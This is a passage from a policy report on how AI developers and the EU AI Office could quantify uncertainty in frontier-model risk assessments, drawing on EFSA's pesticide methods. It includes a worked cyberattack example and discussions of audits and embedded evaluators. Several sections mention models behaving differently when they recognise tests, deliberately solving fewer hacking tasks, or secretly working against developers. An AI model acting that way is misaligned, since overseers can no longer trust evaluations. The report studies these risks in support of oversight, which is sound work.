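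According to the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, the Commission may also approve a code and give it general validity in the EU. Companies could still comply by other adequate means under Article 55, so approval might make little practical difference. Article 56 allows binding common rules if the AI Office considers the code inadequate, but the Office found it adequate in 2025 and would first have to reverse that assessment.

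A technical standard would carry more legal weight than the code, because a company that followed it would be presumed to comply with the duties it covered. Standards bodies usually take years to agree on one, and the field may be too young for a detailed standard on how to test a model. A standard for expressing uncertainty could come sooner, since EFSA's scale and reporting rules depend little on how the underlying tests work.

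An amendment would settle the matter for signatories and non-signatories alike. It need not take long. The Commission proposed a package of changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and they were law by the end of July 2026. However, that package postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems, and companies would probably resist a new duty more than a delay.

### American laws and bills

US states rely more on publication. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessment. New York's RAISE Act, amended to be closer to the Californian law, also relies on a published framework. Neither law requires developers to state a probability or list the sources of uncertainty they have not quantified.

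SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This could discourage a developer from writing "the risk is low" when its staff have serious doubts about the tests. But vague wording still gives the developer some protection, because it is difficult to prove that "low" was false.

US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A permanent board could develop a common way of reporting uncertainty and revise it as the science improved, if Congress gave it the power to set reporting rules.

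## Applying the scheme to an assessment of AI misuse

Suppose a company has built an AI model that is good at writing and analysing software. It plans to let customers use the model over the internet but keep the weights on its own servers. Before release, it has to report to the AI Office how likely the model is to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The probabilities in this example are invented, only to show how EFSA's method would work.

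### Wording the question

The company might first ask, "Is the risk of our model enabling a major cyberattack acceptably low?" By the standards of Benford and colleagues, "major" is too vague, and "acceptably low" mixes the size of the risk with a judgement about whether to tolerate it. A better question is "Will the model, within 12 months of release, contribute to a cyberattack that costs over €500 million and would not otherwise have happened?"

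Attacks of this size are rare, but they have happened. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself.

Two careful people could still read parts of the new question differently, so the assessors define each phrase.

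| Phrase | Definition |
|---|---|
| Within 12 months of release | The attack begins in the 12 months after customers first get access |
| Contribute | The attackers use the model for at least one step of the attack |
| A cyberattack | One operation by one group, however many victims it has |
| Costing over €500 million | Repair costs, lost income and ransom payments worldwide in the year after the attack begins |
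| Would not otherwise have happened | With every other tool available at the time, including rival AI models, the group would not have caused losses this large |

The last definition is the hardest to apply. Investigators might find the model's output on an attacker's computer and still not know what the attacker would have done without it. The definition is still acceptable in principle, because EFSA accepts imaginary studies, and the study here would rerun the same year without the model. In practice, the company and the AI Office could define the answer by a procedure, as EFSA allows for genotoxicity, such as a majority decision by three named investigators after they examine the company's logs.

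The RAND Forecasting Initiative's forecasting question *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) counts any state-backed attack that credible reports describe as AI-enabled, if it disrupts critical infrastructure in one of 19 listed countries before July 2026. An outage of two hours or a loss of $1 million is enough. These criteria make the question easier to settle, but they also include attacks that would have succeeded without AI. The 67 forecasters' final probability was 4%, and no such attack happened.

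The invented question also has gaps. A thousand thefts of €1 million each would not count, and neither would an attack that killed people but caused little financial loss. The AI Office would have to accept these gaps or ask further questions to cover them.

### Finding the sources of uncertainty

The assessors next go through EFSA's checklist. The company justifies releasing the model by claiming that it is not capable enough to make such an attack possible and that its safeguards would withstand attempts to misuse it. The table shows which of these two claims each source of uncertainty affects.

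| Entry in the checklist | Source of uncertainty | Claim affected |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and precision of measurements | Testers may have drawn out less than the model can do, for instance by giving it poor tools | Capability |
| Sampling | Testers ran each task only a few times | Capability |
| Extrapolation | The tests may resemble real attacks poorly, because nobody was defending the targets | Capability |
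| Assumptions about inputs | Attackers' tools may improve more in 12 months than the company assumes | Capability |
| Missing studies | No skilled outsider has tried to get past the safeguards | Safeguards |
| Excluded factors | Someone might steal the weights and run the model without safeguards | Safeguards |
| Excluded factors | Nobody knows which groups would try to use the model or how skilled they are | Both |
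| Dependency between sources of uncertainty | One mistake in testing could make both claims look better than they are | Both |

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used AI models' scores on two sets of 40 hacking tasks to estimate the risk of attacks. Some of the attacks it studied depend on deceiving people, but it had no suitable test of how well a model does this.

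The company's experts discuss all the sources in the table. They conclude that the probability that the capability claim is false is below 10%, and that the probability for the safeguards claim is below 20%. These are approximate probabilities in EFSA's sense. The company could easily make a mistake in the next step, which is to combine them.

### How the two claims combine

The first assumption is that harm is possible only if both claims are false. This means that an incapable model is harmless even without safeguards, and a capable one is harmless as long as its safeguards hold. The probability that both claims are false cannot exceed the probability that the capability claim is false, which is below 10%, so the probability of harm is also below 10%. This limit holds whether or not the claims are independent.

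The company would probably prefer to multiply 10% by 20% and report a probability below 2%. That is correct only if the two failures are independent. In general:

P(both false) = P(capability claim false) × P(safeguards claim false | capability claim false)

The last term is the probability that the safeguards fail if the model is capable. The table shows how much the result depends on this term, assuming a 10% probability that the model is capable.

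| Probability that the safeguards fail if the model is capable | Probability that both claims are false |
|---|---|
| 20%, as if the failures were independent | 2% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% |

To report 2%, the company would have to believe that discovering a dangerous capability would not reduce its confidence in the safeguards at all. This is hard to defend, because a more capable model would attract more skilled attackers, who would try harder to get past the safeguards. Respondents to a survey by Halstead and Righetti also expected safeguards to hold back mainly less skilled attackers. If the same team tested the model's abilities and its safeguards, it may also have overlooked the same thing in both tests.

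A better approach is to ask the experts directly how likely the safeguards are to fail if the model turns out to be capable. If they answer "below 40%", the limit on the probability of harm falls from 10% to 4%, without the company having to assume independence. Murray and colleagues use the same technique for the steps of an attack. They ask experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous one has, then multiply the answers.

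The experts can also take into account that someone has to launch an attack and succeed. If they put the probability of this happening within 12 months below 50%, even if both claims were false, the original limit of 10% falls to 5%.

The same two probabilities give a different result if the safety argument needs both claims to be true. Suppose the safeguards only detect people who ask for help with an attack, and nothing would stop the model if it carried out an attack on its own. The company then argues that the model cannot attack on its own and that the safeguards stop people from using it as an assistant. If either claim is false, a route to harm is open. By the reasoning behind probability bounds analysis, the probability that the argument fails is at most 10% + 20% = 30%.

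Dependence between the two failures matters less in this case. The limit would be 28% if they were independent, and 20% if the capability claim could be false only when the safeguards claim was also false. These are limits on the probability that the argument fails. Harm is less probable, because an attacker would still have to find the open route and use it.

A Model Report that gave probabilities for both claims but did not explain how the claims are related could therefore be consistent with any figure from 2% to 30%. The AI Office would need to see the logic model as well as the probabilities.

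### The conclusion and its condition

The experts left one source of uncertainty out of their probabilities, which is that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It might solve fewer hacking tasks than it could, or refuse requests that it would accept from a real customer. The experts cannot reliably tell whether it recognised the tests, and they feel unable to give even a rough probability that this changed its behaviour.

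This doubt is more serious because it affects both claims. The 10% limit allows for any dependence between the claims, but it relies on the experts' judgement of the capability claim, and they based that judgement on the tests.

EFSA's rules call for a conditional conclusion. For the case in which harm needs both claims to be false, the company could write:

- "If the model behaved in our tests as it would behave for attackers, we are more than 90% certain that it will not, within 12 months of release, contribute to a cyberattack costing over €500 million that would not otherwise have happened. We cannot assess the probability that it behaved this way, because we have no reliable method of finding out whether it recognised the tests."

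Under EFSA's reporting rules, the body of the report would add that the problem affects the evidence on both capability and safeguards and would make the assessment underestimate the risk. It would also describe what might help, such as tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. It could not call the problem "minor" or "unlikely".

If the experts were willing to make a rough judgement after all, the condition could go. Suppose they put the probability that the model behaved differently at below 20%. In the worst case, harm would be certain if it had, so the limit on the probability of harm becomes:

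20% + (80% × 10%) = 28%

The company would then be more than 72% certain of its conclusion, without any conditions. This is much less reassuring than "more than 90%", but the AI Office could use it directly.

### Estimates of the risk from cyberattacks

The probabilities so far were invented, and real ones would have to come largely from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot for the work of Murray and colleagues, explains that many AI risks have no precedent, so there are few past cases to count. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of power plants.

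Murray and colleagues, many of whom work at SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they calculated an expected loss per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. They estimated this loss first without AI and then with AI at different levels of ability.

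Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the models, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses and alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For every estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers at an online workshop and answered again.

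For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five experts, and one human expert looked for implausible values. They could compare the two methods on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much.

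The human answers had problems too. An expert who disagrees with the rest of the group should usually give a wide range. Some experts consistently gave wider ranges when they disagreed more, but for others the width of the range had almost no connection to the level of disagreement. One expert gave a value for attacks with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting figure.

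The results suggest the AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine models. In the other two, the calculated risk fell, partly because the simulated experts gave much narrower ranges than the original data justified. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and do not compare the numbers with later losses.

Murray and colleagues also assume in their models that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so the models cover the capability claim in the invented example but not the safeguards claim. The researchers suggest adding the probability that attackers get past the safeguards as a further factor.

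Halstead and Righetti, of GovAI, studied worms that destroy or encrypt data. They worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which tests how well people predict events, to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first round in mid-2025, but only four experts answered the second.

Respondents considered a scenario in which AI could enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the most powerful kind of attack code, and anyone could download the AI without safeguards. In that scenario, the median expert gave a 41% probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. Both figures were at least three times as high as the same group's estimate without the new capability.

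These ratios imply starting estimates of about 12% for the experts and 5% for the superforecasters. Past attacks provide a rough check. By Halstead and Righetti's count, two worms caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, a rate of about 13% a year. Only NotPetya reached $10 billion, a rate of about 6% a year. The superforecasters' estimate is closer to the 6% rate, but that rate is based on a single attack.

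Nobody can check the 41% and the 15% in the same way, because they depend on a condition that has not been met. The respondents' forecasts of when AI would reach the capability are easier to judge. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. In early 2026 Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing attack code than earlier models, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

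### Estimates of the risk from biology, and a trial

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

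The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI gave half of all non-experts a key laboratory skill, they put the risk at 1.25%. With stronger protection against misuse of the models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA, their estimate fell to 0.4%. So experts can at least give a view on the kind of claim that Murray and colleagues left out.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives similar figures for a narrower event, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. It estimates that the annual probability would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI provided certain skills. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians, although the report's figures may have influenced their answers. To avoid this problem, Halstead and Righetti removed their estimates from the material they sent to respondents.

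Most participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A second test showed an error in the other direction. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the language models of mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports 77 people's predictions of the share of each group that would complete the three main tasks. The table gives the medians.

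| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected the language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, though this may be partly chance because there were only 17 of them.

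So experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. This matters for the invented example because the company there also has to infer from test results what attackers could do. However, the trial used models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence of how much today's models would help.

Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, defined as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results of the trial and saw one another's predictions. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved much closer together. Evidence and discussion evidently helped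 them agree, but it is not yet known whether 0.2% is accurate.

### Broad surveys

Larger surveys cover more risks but define them less precisely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments took no new measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

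Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9–26.4% for this figure. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the experts' average opinion, not the range in which the true risk probably lies. Saeri and colleagues state that their figures summarise belief rather than real-world frequencies.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability of at least 10%. If these 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the probability of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. But the categories overlap. An AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". With enough overlap, the overall probability could be little higher than the largest single figure, so readers cannot work it out from the list.

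Another panel's answers are hard to reconcile with a figure like 85%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% probability of such an event by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying these answers gives a probability of only about 16–18% by 2031. Part of the difference may come from the definitions, because Saeri and colleagues also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy, but it is impossible to tell how much without a well-defined question.

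Some forecasts in the same 2026 survey can soon be checked. The FBI recorded almost $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if AI progressed slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly.

### Are the numbers good enough to regulate on?

There are serious reasons to doubt that the usual methods of risk modelling suit general-purpose AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that these methods come from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI has too many uses for that. The paper also reports that specialists do not agree on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is, although the EU code requires developers to use it.

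Even a carefully estimated number can mislead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that simplified risk scores may encourage "premature closure", because one risk can consist of many scenarios that affect each other. A reader who saw "below 10%" in the invented example might stop asking about smaller attacks or the next model. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially when experts disagree.

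The evidence behind the numbers has often been thin. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described existing studies of AI and biological risk as nascent and often speculative. The Active Site trial has since provided better evidence on one point, but its results were far from what experts had expected.

The usual reply is that verbal ratings have the same weaknesses and hide them. Among the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues, those who answered 0.005% and those who answered 1% might all have accepted "very low", and nobody would have noticed that they disagreed by a factor of 200. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that specific numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree.

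This is a good argument for making developers disclose numbers, but it does not show that a regulator could base a legal limit on them. Suppose the law banned any model that raised the annual risk of a major outbreak above 0.1%. If opinions differed as much as they did in the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the model's legality could depend on which experts gave the estimates.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) nevertheless proposes limits of this kind for misuse. It would express them as expected harm, meaning the probability of each outcome multiplied by its cost, and calculate them with SaferAI's method. The aim is sensible, because common limits would make companies comparable. But expected harm can depend heavily on rare disasters. A 1% probability of losing €50 billion, for example, adds as much to it as the certain loss of €500 million. Murray and colleagues say that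 rare disasters are difficult for experts to estimate, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount, which is the form of the invented question.

As in EFSA's work, the decision determines how precise a number has to be. If the AI Office wanted to know only whether the probability of a €500 million attack was below 20%, a well-supported upper limit of 10% would be enough. If it wanted to be sure that the probability was below 0.1%, the company's experts would need far better evidence about the model, the safeguards or the attackers. They might have to answer that they could not tell, which would be more useful to the AI Office than an answer of "low".

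The estimates could also improve if developers made forecasts that someone can check. A single large event is a poor test. The absence of an attack by July 2026 fits the RAND forecasters' 4%, but it would have fitted 20% almost as well. Smaller claims can be tested sooner and more often. The company in the example could estimate the probability that skilled outsiders will get past its safeguards within three months, or that better tools will raise the model's test scores by more than ten points. After several dozen such forecasts, someone could check whether events that developers call 20% probable happen about a fifth of the time.

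## Who should carry out the analysis and who should check it

The company in the cyberattack example chose the experts, ran the tests the experts relied on and stood to profit from a low estimate. Members of EFSA's panels, by contrast, don't sell the products they assess. The 2002 regulation requires them to declare their interests in writing every year, and EFSA publishes the declarations.

Who carries out the analysis matters most where a conclusion rests on judgement. In EFSA's study of pesticides and the nervous system, expert judgement turned a failing result into a passing one for eight populations. If a developer's own staff used their judgement to pass a model that had failed its tests, few outsiders would know enough to object.

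Product authorisation is a closer parallel to AI regulation than most of EFSA's work. Like an AI developer, a company that wants to sell a new pesticide supplies most of the safety evidence, but public assessors decide what that evidence shows.

### How the EU approves a pesticide

The EU approves the active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest, and member states then authorise the products that contain it. The table shows the main stages for a new substance under the EU's 2009 pesticide regulation and its 2019 transparency regulation.

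| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notifying EFSA of each planned study | The company and its laboratory | Before the study starts |
| Submitting a dossier of studies | The company | No limit |
| Checking that the dossier is complete | One member state, called the rapporteur | 45 days |
| Writing a draft assessment | The rapporteur | 12 months, plus up to 6 if it needs more data |
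| Commenting on the draft | Other member states, the company and the public | 60 days |
| Reviewing the draft and reaching a conclusion | EFSA, with experts from the member states | 4 to 5 months, plus time for any extra data |
| Proposing whether to approve the substance | The Commission, which then puts it to a vote of member states | 6 months |

EU rules specify what the dossier must contain, from feeding studies in rats to trials of residues in crops. Laboratories that do the safety tests must follow good laboratory practice, an international quality standard that lets inspectors trace results back to the raw data. The company must also include relevant peer-reviewed papers from the last ten years, so it cannot rely only on its own studies.

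The rapporteur writes its own assessment rather than only checking the company's. One weakness is that the company chooses the rapporteur for a new substance, although EFSA and the other member states then review its draft assessment. A first approval lasts at most ten years.

The EU added the duty to notify studies after a petition with over a million signatures asked authorities to base pesticide approvals only on published studies that public bodies had commissioned. Companies still commission the studies, but since March 2021 they and their laboratories have had to tell EFSA each study's title, scope, and planned start and end dates.

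Assessors later compare these notifications with the dossier. If the company failed to notify EFSA of a study, or left a notified study out of the dossier, the application is invalid unless the company has a good reason. The company can correct the fault, but must then wait six months for the process to resume. EFSA also publishes the dossier, apart from confidential details such as the manufacturing process, and asks whether anyone knows of other relevant studies.

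### A register of AI tests

A company that can withhold unwelcome results can mislead assessors without falsifying anything. Suppose a model can solve half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. On a random set of 50 such tasks, it would score between about 43% and 57% two-thirds of the time. If the company tested it on ten such sets and reported only the lowest score, that score would typically be about 39%.

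The AI Office could prevent this with a register like EFSA's. Before running the tests it planned to use in its Model Report, a developer would notify the Office of the tasks, the number of runs and the tools the model could use. Registering every test would be unworkable because developers test their models constantly during training. The register could cover only the planned tests if developers also had to disclose any other test that showed a higher level of the same capability.

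### Where the parallel stops

A pesticide company needs approval before it can sell a product, but an AI developer only has to submit its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, and the AI Office does not have to approve it.

The pesticide timetable would be too slow for AI. The stages in the table take over two years even if everyone meets the deadlines, while developers following the code generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

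The evidence is also harder to reach, because only the developer can let outsiders examine an unreleased model, whereas any competent laboratory can repeat a rat study. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. A dossier on the final product would miss the problems behind the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development, and some of the most serious risks, which come from models that companies use internally before release.

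### Auditing the developer's own figures

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to state the probabilities and for the AI Office to check them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and its reviews show what such a check can find.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because newer evidence, including its own tests, showed that the model could not do such work in key fields. An auditor who saw only Anthropic's report might have rejected a conclusion that was probably right.

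METR also examined the next report, from August, and found in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

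METR could compare the public version of the report with a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

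EFSA's method would have exposed this difference. A well-defined question would be whether AI had at least doubled the speed of research. The private version implies a probability below 50% but well above zero, whereas readers of the public version would probably assume it was close to zero. If Anthropic had been required to publish a range, even one as wide as 10–50%, readers would have known that the question was open.

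The terms an auditor works under matter as much as its skill. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it neither vetoed nor redacted it. The AI Office can demand more documents and doesn't need anyone's permission to reach a conclusion.

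The Office lacks staff. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to increase the number of evaluation staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. AI Founders expects enforcement to depend mainly on complaints in the meantime. In October the Commission faced further criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026).

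### A public panel with its own probabilities

The AI Office could follow the pesticide model more closely by taking evidence from the developer and having public experts judge the probabilities. Its scientific panel could do this, since the members would have no product to sell and could judge every developer's models by the same standard.

A pilot in early 2026 suggests that outsiders can assess risks at several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without permission. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

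The meetings themselves would take a manageable amount of expert time. Seven experts met for three days for EFSA's pesticide assessment, a total of 21 expert days. If a panel did the same for each of the four risks that the code always requires developers to consider, one model would take 84 expert days. Ten models a year would take 840, about as many as four people work in a year.

Preparing the evidence would take much more work than the meetings. Recruitment could also be difficult, since most of the cybersecurity experts Murray and colleagues approached did not take part.

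The panel should give its probabilities before it sees the developer's, to avoid anchoring on them. It would still depend on evidence that the developer had produced and selected, and its members would know the model less well than the people who built it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

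Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the terms of two of these agreements, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

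| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for non-public information |
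| Other limits on publication | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What evaluators may disclose about the limits | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect their conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected their conclusions |

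OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that standards for embedded evaluations did not yet exist and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

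Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which is a real safeguard. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But the companies still choose the evaluators. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant further access.

The arrangement with Goodfire is less independent, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

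Embedded evaluators can work fairly fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

METR concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were likely improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. Its analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. As in EFSA's pesticide assessment, the interval covered only part of the uncertainty. EFSA's scale gives a probability range for "likely" but not for "would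 not be surprised". Outside evaluators would therefore need the same reporting rules as developers.

Readers also cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers progress faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

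In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that if evaluators publish only an overall judgement, nobody can tell whether they investigated well, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. A regulator could solve part of this problem by reading the unredacted evidence itself, but outside scientists would still have to trust the regulator's judgement.

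Giving outsiders access also creates more places where secrets can leak. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May, others tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information leaked but considered both incidents near misses.

### Choosing between the designs

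| | Developer quantifies, AI Office audits | Public panel quantifies | Embedded evaluators quantify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Low for the figures, high for the audit | High if members have no ties to developers | Depends on who chooses and pays them |
| Access to evidence | Complete for the developer, partial for the auditor | Whatever the developer supplies or the Office demands | Potentially almost complete, but often narrower |
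| Cost to the public | Low | High | Low if evaluators have other funding |
| Speed | Fast | Slow | Weeks or months, but work can start before release |
| Confidentiality | Few outsiders see secrets | All panel members need secure access | Evaluators hold secrets and the public sees redacted reports |

The designs are easy to combine. Developers should quantify the uncertainty first, because they know most about the model and would learn from the exercise. The AI Office could check every report briefly and ask its panel for separate probabilities only when the decision depends on them, for instance when a developer's range includes the level that would trigger further action.

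Embedded evaluators would be most useful as a source of evidence for both the Office and the panel. They could establish what the developer tested, what it left out and whether its staff disagree with the published figure. For this role, the Office should choose them from a list of qualified organisations, with developers paying into a common fund. That would cost developers more than the current pilots, but no evaluator would depend on the goodwill of the company it was assessing.

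### How a developer could game the rules

A developer could choose experts who are likely to give low probabilities. EFSA's rule that assessors record the experts' names and reasoning would help guard against this, and the AI Office could select some of the experts itself. It could also give each expert a permanent code number, so that their forecasts could be scored over several years without revealing who made them.

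Scoring can work with a few dozen forecasts. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 10% to each of 30 unrelated events whose true probability is 30%. If the Office questioned any expert for whom seven or more such events happened, it would question this one about 84% of the time. It would wrongly question an expert whose 10% was accurate less than 3% of the time. The forecasts would have to cover modest events, such as whether testers get past a safeguard within a month, because catastrophes are too rare to score.

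A company could also get a reassuring answer by asking a narrow question, as the €500 million cut-off in the cyberattack example showed. Or it could divide one risk into 20 scenarios and report a probability of "below 1%" for each, although the total could be almost 20%. The Office should therefore set a core list of questions for all developers and require an overall probability for each type of risk. The list will have gaps, so developers and the scientific panel should be able to add questions.

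Developers could hide the largest risks in the list of unquantified uncertainties. The AI Office could require a reason for each entry, as EFSA does, and also compare developers. If three companies had estimated the probability that their models behaved differently in tests, a fourth that said it could not do so would have to explain why. The Office could also ask its panel to quantify that uncertainty, and treat the assessment as inconclusive if the panel could not rule out a high probability.

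Developers might also give ranges so wide that nobody could prove them wrong. The remedy is to base decisions on the upper end of the range. A developer that reported 0–40% would then face the same consequences as one that reported 40%, so it would have a reason to look for better evidence.

Company lawyers could write a paragraph such as "tests may not reflect real-world behaviour" and paste it into every report. The Office could refuse any entry that did not name the test affected and the assumption the developer had made about it. Spot checks would discourage boilerplate that got past this rule. If each of a report's four main risk sections had an independent 25% chance of close inspection, a developer that used boilerplate in all four would have a 68% chance of having at least one inspected.

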